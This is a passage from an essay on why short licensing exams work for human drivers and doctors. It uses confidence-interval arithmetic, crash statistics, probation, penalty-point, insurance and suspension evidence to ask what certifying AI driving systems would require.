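# Why short licensing exams work for people, and what deployed AI systems lack

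## What a short exam can show

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as driving a car on public roads or practising medicine. Authorities usually grant it after certification, which Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define as an independent body's finding that a system complies with the rules that apply to it. People were certified long before machines were. Fisher and colleagues note that in twelfth-century Europe, membership of a craft guild was itself a certificate of a craftsman's skill. Modern licensing relies heavily on exams, and some are very short for what they permit. A driving test lasts under an hour, and those who pass may drive for decades.

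In *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test*, an essay on software testing, Gavran assumes that current AI systems would easily pass the written exam and road test that people take. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, sees every reason to believe that an AI could pass final medical exams as well as students do. Neither offers test results, but the claim about driving is easy to accept, since the robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles through June 2026 with no human driver in the car. Yet both writers deny that passing the exam should earn an AI system a licence, and few people would grant one on that basis. So either the exam is inadequate for people too, or it is adequate for them because of something outside the exam.

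One possibility is that society does much of its checking later. Post-certification feedback is whatever detects and corrects a licence holder's failures after the exam. For drivers and doctors it takes four main forms:

- Probation is a first period of practice under supervision or tighter limits, before full permission.
- Penalty points are a running record of violations that triggers a sanction when it reaches a set total.
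- Insurance pricing can follow the insured party's own claims record, a practice known as experience rating, so that a driver who keeps crashing pays more.
- Suspension and revocation are the temporary and the permanent withdrawal of permission to operate.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose that a candidate has some unknown probability *p* of failing on any given mile, that every mile carries the same risk, and that what happens on one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find how bad the candidate could be despite a clean record, look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

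(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever somebody reports a complication rate of zero. They gave it for samples above 30.

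A driving test of 15 miles falls below that range, so the exact formula is safer. It gives 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or 0.18, while the shortcut gives 0.20. An examiner who has watched 15 faultless miles can therefore exclude, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one every five and a half miles. That is a very weak guarantee, because this limit is some 95,000 times the human crash rate. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's report for the American research institute RAND, puts the human rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or roughly one per half a million miles.

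A driver who crashes a hundred times as often as average would still complete a 15-mile test without a crash 99.7% of the time. A candidate who makes a serious error once every hundred miles would have a clean test 86% of the time. But one who makes a serious error every three miles would have only about a 0.2% chance, so the test does screen out gross incompetence. These figures overstate what the test can detect because they treat all miles as alike, and 15 miles around one town on a dry afternoon include no ice or darkness.

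Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for driverless cars. They wrote it in terms of reliability *R*, the chance of getting through a mile without failure, and confidence *C*, so that *C* = 1 − *R*^*n*. With *C* at 95% it is the same rule. The distance depends on what counts as a failure:

| Failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
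| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death, at a round 1.2 | 1.2 | 250 million |
| Death, US rate in 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Death, US rate in early 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |

The figure of 1.2 deaths is now slightly out of date. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives 1.19 for 2024 and an estimated 1.10 for 2025. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025. As human driving gets safer, a new driving system must cover more miles to show that it is equally safe.

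A fleet of 100 test cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If there were no deaths, that distance would show only that the fatality rate is below an upper limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish safety in advance, at least for deaths and injuries.

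Waymo has now driven about as far as their lower figure, but it did so largely by carrying passengers, and it has had some failures. By its own data, it had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Because that category combines deaths and serious injuries, it does not establish the fatality rate by itself. The evidence for the combined category is strong, though, and no exam could have produced it.

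### What the examiner already knows

Driving examiners have expectations about a candidate before the test begins, and statistical methods can take such expectations into account. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through an example in which radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent had a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one.

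The analyst can also use background knowledge. She expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and before seeing any data she thinks it 95% likely that the risk is below 0.75%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines that expectation (the prior) with the data from the same 167 patients. This lowers the upper limit on the risk sixteen-fold, to 0.11%, without any additional patients.

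Statisticians have several standard priors for representing ignorance, but Winkler and colleagues show that these disagree badly when there are no failures to count. With 167 patients, the upper limit can be anywhere from nearly zero to 1.8%, depending on the prior, and with ten patients, anywhere from nearly zero to 23.8%. So an examiner who turns to these priors for a truly new kind of candidate has no neutral number to report.

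This is a statistical version of the shared-background explanation, which holds that examiners already know how people perceive, reason and mature, so a short exam only has to confirm that the candidate is an ordinary case. Gavran puts the point most directly, arguing that we trust new drivers both because they passed and because they are human. Human skill is regular enough that we can extrapolate from an hour's drive to the rest of their driving. Similarly, Gavran argues that a handful of tests can reassure us about code a person wrote, because we know what mistakes people tend to make and can check for them. An AI agent may make stranger mistakes, so Gavran would ask it for far more tests, and preferably a formal model of what the program is meant to do.

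The examiner has to extrapolate, because her prior knowledge of human drivers does not by itself make the exam a useful measure of crash risk. Even if that knowledge were worth only half a million miles of experience, 15 more miles would shift her estimate by about 0.003%. She watches mirror checks, lane position, and the approach to a junction. She can learn something about crash risk from these only because, in people, they correlate with the rest of driving competence.

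The law also relies directly on an applicant's background. A gifted twelve-year-old who could pass the road test would still get no licence. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, observe that driving tests do not stress handling novel situations or using common sense to read a scene. Licensing covers these indirectly, through a minimum age, supervised instruction and a short period of observation by an official. They attribute the success of this approach to long experience with human abilities and cognitive development, "plus mandatory insurance". They say that no comparable test of mature judgement exists for self-driving cars.

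### What happens after the exam

Insurance is part of the other explanation, which is feedback after the exam. On this view the exam can be weak because it is only the first filter. A bad driver who passes will collect points, pay higher premiums and eventually lose the licence, and society accepts the damage done in the meantime. Even Gavran, who argues from human predictability, adds that we restrict a driver as soon as signs of unpredictability appear, such as failing eyesight or alcohol, and that restriction is also a form of feedback after certification.

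Koopman and Wagner propose applying the idea to machines. The field usually aims for a "positive risk balance", meaning that the automated car is safer than a human-driven one. Developers cannot confirm this before deployment, for the reasons Kalra and Paddock gave, but they cannot justify deployment without confirming it. Koopman and Wagner illustrate the problem with an ambitious test programme of 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data to feed the simulator, and 10 million miles of road testing to check it. A hazard that turns up on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recorded data and a 90% chance of being absent from the road test. One such hazard would hardly matter, but if there are fifty different ones, the fleet will meet one every two million miles on average.

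They propose a "positive trust balance", in which the developer deploys on a reasonable expectation of safety, acknowledges that this expectation is highly uncertain, and makes a binding commitment to reduce the uncertainty with data from operation. The approach requires as much validation before deployment as is practicable, rigorous engineering, feedback from the field, and a strong safety culture. The less confident the developer is at launch, the stricter the monitoring must be afterwards. They also rule out setting a low standard at launch on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs.

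The rule of three also raises an objection to relying on feedback. If deaths are so rare that it takes 275 million miles to learn anything about them before deployment, counting them after deployment is just as slow, and the public is exposed in the meantime. Koopman and Wagner accept this. They reject the traditional recall model, in which a maker waits for a clear trend in accidents, and ask developers to track near misses and other early signs of trouble, as aviation does. Near misses are usually far more common than crashes, so they provide information sooner and with less harm. Penalty points for human drivers follow the same logic, since drivers get them mostly for speeding and similar violations, which are frequent, and hardly ever for deaths.

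### Do AI drivers lack what we assume in people?

Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in France, makes the strongest claim for the importance of background. He writes that we assume a person who passes the driving test has a mental model of the world, understands the traffic rules, is aware of other drivers' intentions, and can make ethical judgements in unforeseen circumstances. An AI that passes the same test has none of these abilities. It has shown only that its outputs can resemble a competent driver's under controlled conditions. Similarly, an AI could have the knowledge that a medical exam measures and still lack empathy, judgement, accountability and the ability to justify a decision.

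"None" is hard to reconcile with how robotaxis work in 2026. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a car that combines cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of its surroundings and compares this with a detailed stored map. Separate onboard software checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Developers test the system in simulations where the other vehicles react to what it does. Waymo also says that models that process images and language together can improve reasoning about a scene, and gives the example of a police officer's hand signals at a crash site. These features look like working counterparts to a world model, knowledge of the rules and some grasp of what others intend. Ethical judgement in unforeseen circumstances has a less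 clear counterpart.

This is a company's description of how its own product is designed, and it doesn't measure the product's ability. Results on the road are stronger evidence, and not all of them come from Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

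Sifakis holds that understanding is a "cognitive" property that no amount of outward behaviour can reveal. A car may stop at a red light without knowing that it is obeying a rule, but an examiner cannot see a human candidate's understanding either and has to infer it from behaviour. If Sifakis means abilities that show in driving, "none" is too strong for current robotaxis. If he means an inner understanding that does not show in driving, a road record can neither support nor refute the claim, and a licensing authority would have little use for it.

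A narrower argument in the same paper seems more damaging. People are roughly consistent. Someone who can handle a hard junction will handle an easy one, so an examiner can test a few demanding manoeuvres and assume the driver can manage the rest. Sifakis cites simulation experiments in which AI driving systems handled a difficult scenario, then failed in one that differed only in having less traffic or more room. For a system that is inconsistent in this way, a short exam loses most of its value, however well the system performs. Unlike the claim about understanding, this one can be tested on each system.

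Sifakis also argues that we trust people partly because they know the rules bind them and can suffer for breaking them, while a machine's penalty is a negative score in a value system that somebody wrote for it. This argument concerns feedback more than background, and it covers only one way feedback works. Another is removal, since taking a dangerous driver off the road protects other people whether or not the driver minds.

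### Why it matters which explanation is right

If short exams work for people mainly because of feedback, then what AI systems lack is mostly institutions, and those can be built. A legislature can require a trial period, a public record of incidents, insurance, and a power to withdraw permission. If short exams work mainly because people share a background, which no law can give a machine, the same institutions would still be worth having, but a larger number of dangerous systems would pass the exam. Those systems would fail in ways that nobody had thought to monitor, and the authorities would learn of the failures from the victims. AI systems would then need much heavier testing before release than people do, and a longer period under tight limits afterward.

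The two explanations overlap. Examiners know what to expect of a human candidate because generations of drivers have left records of crashes, claims and convictions, so this background knowledge is partly feedback from earlier drivers. Regulators can gain similar knowledge of a machine. Once a robotaxi has driven a hundred million miles in familiar cities, its regulator knows it almost as well as the radiologist knows the old contrast agent, as long as the next version of the software resembles the last.

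## New car drivers

Great Britain introduced its practical driving test in 1935, and it is still short. According to the official guide *What happens during the test*, a candidate drives for around 40 minutes, for part of the drive without turn-by-turn instructions. She also reads a number plate from 20 metres, answers questions about vehicle safety, and reverses the car. She passes if she makes no serious faults and no more than 15 minor ones.

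The candidate can be as young as 17. She must have passed a theory test, but the law sets no minimum hours or months of practice. The examiner doesn't see most of her preparation. In several surveys, new drivers reported averages of 37 to 52 hours with an instructor and another 13 to 20 with family or friends, according to the Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)* (2026), a consultation paper on changing the rules.

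Once she passes, a new driver may drive unsupervised, at night, on a motorway and with a car full of friends, but she faces a stricter penalty if she is caught breaking the law. Under the Road Traffic (New Drivers) Act 1995, every new driver, whatever her age, serves two years of probation. If she reaches six penalty points in that time, the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) automatically revokes her licence. Points from her learner days count too, according to the government's page *Penalty points (endorsements)*. Speeding usually brings three points and using a hand-held phone brings six, so she can lose her licence for a single phone offence. She then becomes a learner again and must retake and pass both the theory and practical tests.

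After two years the ordinary rules apply. A driver who collects 12 points within three years faces a ban of at least six months, and the court may order her to take an extended test with about 70 minutes of driving. The court must order the extended test for dangerous driving. Her insurer sets her premium by her age, experience, claims record and type of car.

### The first months alone

*Learning to Drive Safely*, a review of research on the learner period, reports that crash rates are low while a supervisor sits in the car, peak just after the driver passes her test and gets her licence, fall quickly for about six months, and then fall more slowly. *A new GB learning to drive syllabus and process* (2013) reports that in Britain, the average driver who starts at 17 is 50% less likely to have a collision after one year than in the first six months.

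That British figure comes from *Cohort II*, a survey of learner and new drivers that Wells and colleagues published in 2008. The sample began with 42,851 learners. Just over 10,000 new drivers remained six months after the test, and fewer than 2,000 after three years. If careless drivers were more likely to stop answering, the later figures would make new drivers look safer than they were.

American figures show a gentler decline. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* gives crash rates for young drivers licensed in Ohio. Those licensed at 16 had 26.0 crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first two months and 129.7 in the first year, so the monthly rate fell by a fifth, from 13 in the first two months to about 10 over the rest of the year. For those licensed at 18, the monthly rate fell by almost a third, from about 20 to 14.

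Growing older could explain part of any such decline, but a few months is not much time to mature. TRL, a British transport research organisation, reviewed the evidence and concluded that experience after the test matters more than age. Collision risk falls most in the first six months, and there is some evidence that most of that reduction comes within the first 1,000 miles. Experience gained before the test seemed to make no difference to later collision risk, even though learners spend many hours on it. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, interviewed new drivers over that period. The drivers described changes in their skill, their appetite for thrills, and how they felt about the status of being a driver. These changes may help explain the decline, but interviews can't show how much each one contributes.

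Much of this improvement seems to need no institution. A driver who brakes late and frightens herself brakes earlier the next time. This is also post-certification feedback, but it comes from the road rather than from the police or an insurer. Because new drivers would get safer anyway, it is harder to show that probation or penalty points make them safer. A fair test needs a comparison group that is gaining experience at the same rate.

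That comparison is hard to make in Britain. The Department for Transport reports that drivers aged 17 to 24 hold 6% of licences but were involved in 24% of fatal and serious collisions in 2024. For every billion miles they drove, 127 of them were killed or seriously injured at the wheel, compared with 60 at ages 25 to 29 and 24 at ages 56 to 60. But the department does not link collision records to DVLA licence records for statistical purposes, so it has no equivalent figures for new drivers, even though Britain has had a probation scheme for them since 1997.

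### What the test predicts

Jenkins, in *Car driving before and after passing the driving test*, surveyed a national sample of people who took the British test in 1974 and 1975, and asked those who passed about their mileage and accidents a year later. Younger drivers did best on the test but had the highest accident rates in their first year, which suggests that the test did not measure crash risk well.

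The Ohio data point the other way, since 16-year-olds failed least often, scored best on the driving part of the test, and then had the fewest crashes. But Ohio required drivers under 18 to complete formal training and then drive under restrictions, and anyone who waited until 18 avoided both. The younger group may have crashed less because of those rules, or because of the kind of family that gets a child licensed at 16. Applicants from poorer neighbourhoods failed more often, with 38.5% failing their first road test in the lowest-status tenth of areas, against 25.4% in the highest. We therefore cannot determine from a comparison between age groups whether an individual's score itself helps predict their crash risk.

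A more direct study, West and Hall's *Accident liability of novice drivers*, followed 809 young British learners to see which measures taken during training predicted passing the test and which predicted accidents in the following year. Hours of practice and ratings of skill, confidence and careful decision-making predicted passing. Different measures predicted accidents, even after West and Hall controlled for mileage: the learner's general social deviance (a willingness to break rules in everyday life), her attitude to breaking the rules of the road, and the instructor's guess at whether she would have an accident.

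An examiner can see skill in 40 minutes but can't easily see a willingness to break rules, since candidates tend to obey the speed limit while someone is marking them. The instructor has spent dozens of hours with the candidate, probably including some when the candidate was in a bad mood. The instructor's guess had some value, which suggests that evidence of a driver's willingness to break rules exists before licensing, and that a short exam is a poor way to collect it.

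An Australian parliamentary committee concluded in 1982 that no available test could refuse licences to likely crashers without also refusing "very large numbers of drivers who would subsequently be accident free" (quoted in McLachlan, 2022, *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve*). In a hypothetical example, 150 of every 1,000 new drivers will crash in their first year, which is close to the Ohio rate. A much-improved test fails 60% of those 150 and 20% of the other 850. It refuses 90 future crashers and 170 people who would not have crashed, so about two thirds of the refusals are mistakes. The other 60 future crashers pass. Luck also limits how well any test can predict crashes, because a crash often depends on what another driver does.

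Some critics go further and want to abolish the test. An article in Vice argues that there is no evidence that driving tests accomplish anything. It notes that American candidates can retake the test until they pass, and that in some states it lasts only 15 minutes. When the state of Georgia suspended road tests early in the pandemic, Rebecca Weast of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety looked for research on the possible effect and found no good studies of whether tests improve safety. Driver education, which is longer than the test and has attracted more research, does not look effective either. In an experiment in DeKalb County, Georgia, researchers randomly assigned about 16,000 teenagers to one of two courses or to no course. A later analysis found 8% more crashes in the trained group, whose members had been able to get their licences sooner.

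The article's most interesting evidence is a natural experiment in California, which let undocumented immigrants apply for licences in 2015 and issued more than 600,000 in the first year. Vehicle registrations suggested that nearly all of these people had already been driving. Researchers compared crash rates before and after the change, county by county, and found an effect "statistically indistinguishable from zero", so passing a test had apparently not changed how these people drove.

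But 600,000 people were about 1.5% of California's population. If the test had cut their crashes by a fifth, the statewide crash rate would have fallen by well under 1%. Comparing counties helps only where the new licence holders were concentrated. Most of them had already learned on the road, so we can infer little from the result about a 17-year-old who has never driven alone and practises for 50 hours because there is a test to pass.

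Nearly all the research on test scores also has a statistical problem, because it covers only people who eventually passed. A candidate who cannot stay in her lane fails and practises more, so the crash data never include her as the driver she was on the day she failed. A weak correlation between scores and crashes among people who passed is therefore compatible with a test that usefully holds back the weakest candidates. Retakes complicate the comparison further. Sexton and Grayson, in *The accident history and behaviours of new drivers*, reanalysed the Cohort II data and suggested that people who pass first time are a sub-group with characteristics of their own.

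The critics are right that the test does not separate safe licensed drivers from dangerous ones. But they have not shown that it fails to screen out incompetent applicants, which is all that such a short exam can do under the rule of three.

### Restricting new drivers

Feedback after the test can prevent crashes by deterring bad driving through fear of a penalty, removing bad drivers from the road, or giving new drivers time to learn before they face the worst conditions. Each produces a different pattern in the data. Deterrence should weaken when drivers stop expecting to be caught, removal should protect people only while the banned drivers actually stop driving, and the benefits of learning should continue after the restrictions on new drivers end.

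Graduated licensing gives new drivers permission in stages, mainly to help them learn. *Supporting New Drivers in Great Britain* (Helman et al., 2022) describes it as encouraging more varied practice before the test, then temporarily restricting driving in the dark and carrying passengers of the driver's own age, both known dangers. New Zealand adopted the first such system in 1987.

There is good evidence that graduated driver licensing reduces crashes among the youngest drivers. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011), a Cochrane review (a systematic survey of studies under a strict protocol), covers 34 studies of 21 programmes, most of them American. Crashes fell in every place studied. Among 16-year-olds, the median fall in crashes per head of population was 15.5% in the first year.

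If a new rule makes 16-year-olds wait longer for a licence, fewer of them drive, so their crashes per head of population fall even if no driver becomes safer. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*, a study of Queensland, Australia, avoided this problem by counting crashes per 10,000 novice licences. After the state brought in a stricter licensing system, single-vehicle crashes involving novices fell by about 11.5% a year, and those that killed or seriously injured someone fell by about 4.5% a year. The rates did not clearly drop when the system began. We would expect a gradual decline if drivers trained under the new rules slowly replaced those trained under the old ones, but other safety trends could also cause one.

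*Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) offers evidence on what happens when the restrictions end. It analysed quarterly fatal crash rates in every American state from 1986 to 2007, comparing states and periods that had strong programmes, meaning limits on both night driving and passengers, with those that had none of the main elements.

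| Age of driver | Fatal crash rate under strong programmes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% lower | 35% to 16% lower |
| 17 | 9% lower | 17% lower to 1% higher |
| 18 | 12% higher | 1% to 23% higher |
| 19 | 5% higher | 2% lower to 13% higher |
| 16 to 19 together | 3% lower | 8% lower to 3% higher |

The benefit at 16 is large, but there is no clear benefit across all four ages combined. There are at least two explanations for the rise at 18. Some teenagers may put off getting a licence until they are too old for the restrictions, and so start driving at 18 with no experience. Or young people who learn under the restrictions may miss practice at things they will later have to do, such as driving at night with friends in the car. The high crash rate among Ohioans who got their licences at 18 fits the first explanation, although people who wait may differ in other ways.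 A scheme that covers new drivers of every age, as Britain's probation does, would remove the reason to wait.

On this evidence, graduated licensing works by keeping inexperienced drivers out of the most dangerous situations. It removes them from the road only partially, since they can still make less risky trips. The evidence that it makes them better drivers later is much weaker, at least in the United States.

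Research on longer learning periods before the test has the same difficulty. The Department for Transport reviewed six evaluations of minimum learning periods in North America. Four found between 5% and 33% fewer crashes, and two, both from California, detected no effect. A 2013 study pooled the American states that had introduced a minimum period and found 7% fewer fatal crashes per head among 16- and 17-year-olds. Requiring a minimum number of supervised hours had no significant effect. If a required wait reduces crashes per head but required practice doesn't, much of the gain may come from having fewer teenagers at the wheel. That would fit TRL's finding that experience before the test seems unrelated to later risk.

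Even so, Britain's reform proposals concentrate on the period before the test. From January to May 2026 the Department for Transport consulted on a minimum learning period, which would be three or six months according to its *Reminder* (2026). It might come with a set number of hours and a compulsory syllabus. The department also sought views on a lower alcohol limit for new drivers. In *Driving Licences* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Greenwood said that the government was not considering limits on passengers or night driving, as in American graduated licensing. By late November the government had still not responded to its road safety consultations, according to Road Safety GB's *RAC urges Government to introduce alcolocks for repeat drink-drive offenders*. A panel of 30 young people is also studying training, testing and licensing, and its findings are due in summer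 2027, according to PACTS's *Young Drivers’ Commission to give young people a leading voice* (2026).

Northern Ireland sets its own licensing rules and, unlike Great Britain, has a graduated scheme, which began on 1 October 2026. New drivers must display a special plate for two years and face limits on night driving and passengers, according to nidirect's official guide, *Graduated Driver Licensing for newly qualified drivers* (2026). Learners must also complete a training programme and a logbook. The minister responsible said that drivers aged 17 to 23 caused collisions that killed or seriously injured 164 people in 2024, according to 4ni's *Countdown Continues To Graduated Driver Licensing* (2026). It is too early for results, but Great Britain could serve as a comparison group if it started linking its records.

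New drivers in Britain rarely volunteer for extra help. A government-funded trial called Driver2020 offered learners and new drivers five kinds of support, including a logbook app and a written agreement with a parent or other mentor to avoid risky trips at first. Uptake ranged from 3% to 16.5%, depending on the offer. None of the five groups reported fewer collisions in the first year than the control group. Only 3% used the logbook, so even if it had halved their collisions, the group's total would have fallen by about 1.5%, far too little for the trial to detect. The Department for Transport reasonably treats the low uptake as an argument for making support compulsory, but the trial leaves open whether any of the five kinds works.

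### Penalty points

Penalty points seem to come rather late for new drivers, who can easily have their first crash before they receive any. In British surveys, more than 19% of new drivers reported an accident within six months of passing the test, while traffic offences in the same months were relatively rare. Inexperience explains many early crashes, and drivers don't get points for mistakes like failing to notice that the van ahead is about to turn.

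Points systems do seem to change drivers' behaviour when a country first introduces them. In *Driving Licenses Based on Points Systems*, a meta-analysis, Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño (2012) pooled evaluations from around the world and found that accidents, injuries and deaths fell by 15% to 20% at first. The effect wore off within about 18 months, and they concluded that points systems need sustained enforcement.

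A large immediate effect that fades looks like deterrence. Drivers hear about the new system and slow down, then discover how rarely police stop them. If points worked mainly by removing bad drivers, the benefit would start small and grow, since it takes time to collect enough points for a ban. A publicity campaign or a burst of policing at the launch could also have caused some of the initial drop, so the meta-analysis probably overstates the effect of the points themselves.

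Better evidence for deterrence comes from following the same drivers over time. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, Dionne, Pinquet and colleagues (2011) did this with records from the public insurer in Quebec, Canada. A driver with many points has more to lose from the next offence than a driver with none, so if the threat of a ban works, she should commit fewer offences as she nears the limit. But drivers with many points are also worse drivers on average, which tends to make offences rise with points in the raw data. After accounting for such lasting differences between drivers, the researchers found that drivers did become more careful as their points brought them closer to a ban.

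Revocation under the six-point rule is harder to classify. Police Professional's *Teenagers drive into trouble over six-point rule* (2017) reports DVLA figures that show 5,853 drivers aged up to 25 lost their licences this way between November 2011 and November 2016, of whom 2,105 were 17 to 19. The true total is higher, since the count leaves out anyone who never applied to start again as a learner. But the rule sets no minimum time off the road, so a revoked driver can apply for a provisional licence and drive under supervision until she passes again. The rule mainly requires her to pass a second exam that measures skill, although she has usually lost her licence for breaking rules. The consultation asks whether such drivers should also have to serve any new minimum learning period, which would at least keep them supervised for longer.

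### Insurance

Insurers react to crashes rather than to the offences covered by the points system. French law fixes how claims change premiums, using a scale known as *bonus-malus*, while British insurers set their own discounts for claim-free years. Every French driver has a coefficient, starting at 1.00, that multiplies her basic premium. A year without an at-fault claim multiplies the coefficient by 0.95, and each at-fault claim multiplies it by 1.25, or by 1.125 if she shares the blame. Insurers drop any digits after the second decimal place. The coefficient can't go below 0.50 or above 3.50.

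Suppose a driver's basic premium stays at €1,000, ignoring any surcharge insurers may add for beginners. After three claim-free years, her coefficient is 0.85. In the fourth year, she either has no claim or causes one accident, and she has no claims after that.

| End of year | Premium with no claims | Premium with one at-fault claim in year 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €850 | €850 | €0 |
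| 4 | €800 | €1,060 | €260 |
| 5 | €760 | €1,000 | €240 |
| 6 | €720 | €950 | €230 |
| 7 | €680 | €900 | €220 |
| 8 | €640 | €850 | €210 |

She needs four clean years to get back to where she was before the accident. She keeps paying more than she would have without it, by a shrinking amount, until she reaches the minimum of 0.50. By then the claim has cost her €2,260 in extra premiums. The scale also raises her premium more for a second accident than for the first. The accident in year 4 raised her next premium by €260 over what it would have been, and another in year 5 would raise it by €320, from €1,000 to €1,320.

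Economists use that last feature to test whether insurance prices change how people drive. A claim gives the driver a stronger reason to be careful, which should make another claim less likely. But it also suggests that she was already a risky driver, which makes another claim more likely. In *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data*, Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet (2003) devised a way to separate these two effects using the timing of claims. They applied it to French policyholders and found no evidence that the incentive affected driving.

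Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour (2013) extended the method in *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection and Learning in Automobile Insurance*, using French data from 1995 to 1997. They found an effect of incentives only among people with less than 15 years of driving experience. For those with less than five years, both incentives and learning had an effect. This is encouraging for new drivers, who have the most room to improve, but less so for experience rating as a permanent check on everyone, because the effect seems to disappear in drivers with long-settled habits.

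The clearest result comes from Quebec, where the public insurer began setting premiums by drivers' penalty points in 1992. Dionne, Pinquet and colleagues found that traffic violations fell by 15%. French claims are a noisier measure than violations, because a driver may pay for a small dent herself instead of reporting it, to protect her coefficient.

The evidence for experience rating thus modestly supports deterrence. Experience rating could also, in principle, remove drivers from the road, because a driver with enough claims may be unable to afford insurance, but she may then drive uninsured. Insurers can do little experience rating just after a driver passes her test, when it would help most, because she has no record. Her premium depends largely on how other people her age have driven, so the insurer relies on background knowledge, much as the examiner does. Insurers could address this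 by measuring the driving itself. Visavadia (2026), in *New safety ratings proposed for young driver car insurance*, reports plans to study whether a safety rating within motor insurance could encourage young people to drive more safely.

### Losing the licence

Suspension, revocation and disqualification are meant to take drivers off the road, but they only work if the driver stops driving, and many don't. In *Observational Study of the Extent of Driving While Suspended for Alcohol Impaired Driving*, McCartt, Geary and Berning (2003) had observers watch people who had lost their licences after a first drink-driving offence. Of those seen travelling in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, 88% were driving. In Bergen County, New Jersey, where the penalties for driving while suspended were harsher, 36% were. The samples were small, with fewer than a hundred people in total, and the two places differ in more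 than their penalties. Still, a ban that depends on obedience removes only some of the drivers it covers, and the proportion may depend on the penalties for breaking it.

Impounding a car relies less on the driver's obedience than suspending a licence does. In 1995, California began impounding the vehicles of people caught driving while suspended or without a licence. *An Evaluation of the Specific Deterrent Effects of Vehicle Impoundment* (DeYoung, 1999) compared these drivers over the following year with similar drivers caught in 1994, before the law took effect. First offenders who lost their cars had about 25% fewer crashes, and repeat offenders about 38% fewer. The impoundment usually lasted 30 days, so some of the reduction over the year must have come from deterrence or from drivers being unable to get their cars back.

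Many licence suspensions have little to do with dangerous driving. Vice cites a study that found 5.5% of New Jersey licences were under suspension in 2018, 91% of them for reasons unrelated to driving, such as unpaid fines. Suspending someone for a debt removes a driver whom nobody has shown to be dangerous. It may also make suspensions less informative, since a police officer who finds a suspended driver cannot assume that the driver is dangerous.

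Instead of suspending a drink-driver's licence, authorities can restrict her car with an alcohol interlock, a breathalyser wired to the ignition that stops the engine from starting if the driver has drunk too much. Road Safety GB describes a review of the evidence by the RAC, a British motoring organisation. In France, between 1.6% and 2.1% of drivers reoffended after completing an interlock programme, compared with 6% of those who had only had their licences suspended. Drivers who agree to an interlock may be more motivated to change, so the device may not account for the whole difference. In California, fitting an interlock within two years of an arrest was associated with a 17% fall in reoffending and an estimated 26% fall in related crashes.

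## Doctors

Becoming a doctor in the United States takes far longer than becoming a driver. A candidate must earn a medical degree, which usually takes four years after college, and pass national exams. Most candidates take the United States Medical Licensing Examination, whose three parts take four days. After graduating, candidates work under senior doctors in a residency that lasts three to seven years, depending on the specialty. States generally grant a full licence after one to three years of residency.

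Residency is closer to true probation than the British scheme for new drivers, which only makes the penalties stricter. A resident treats real patients, but a senior doctor checks her decisions and lets her do more alone as she improves. The senior doctor can also correct small mistakes that no patient would complain about.

Once a doctor practises independently, a hospital decides whether to give her clinical privileges, meaning permission to treat its patients, and can later restrict or suspend them. The state medical board controls her licence. *About Physician Discipline*, a guide from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), explains that boards investigate complaints from patients, colleagues and hospitals. Boards can order anything from a training course to revocation, and can suspend a licence immediately if patients are in danger. An injured patient can also sue for malpractice,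 and the doctor's insurer usually pays any settlement. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a proposal to license clinical AI on the same model.

### What exams and early conduct predict

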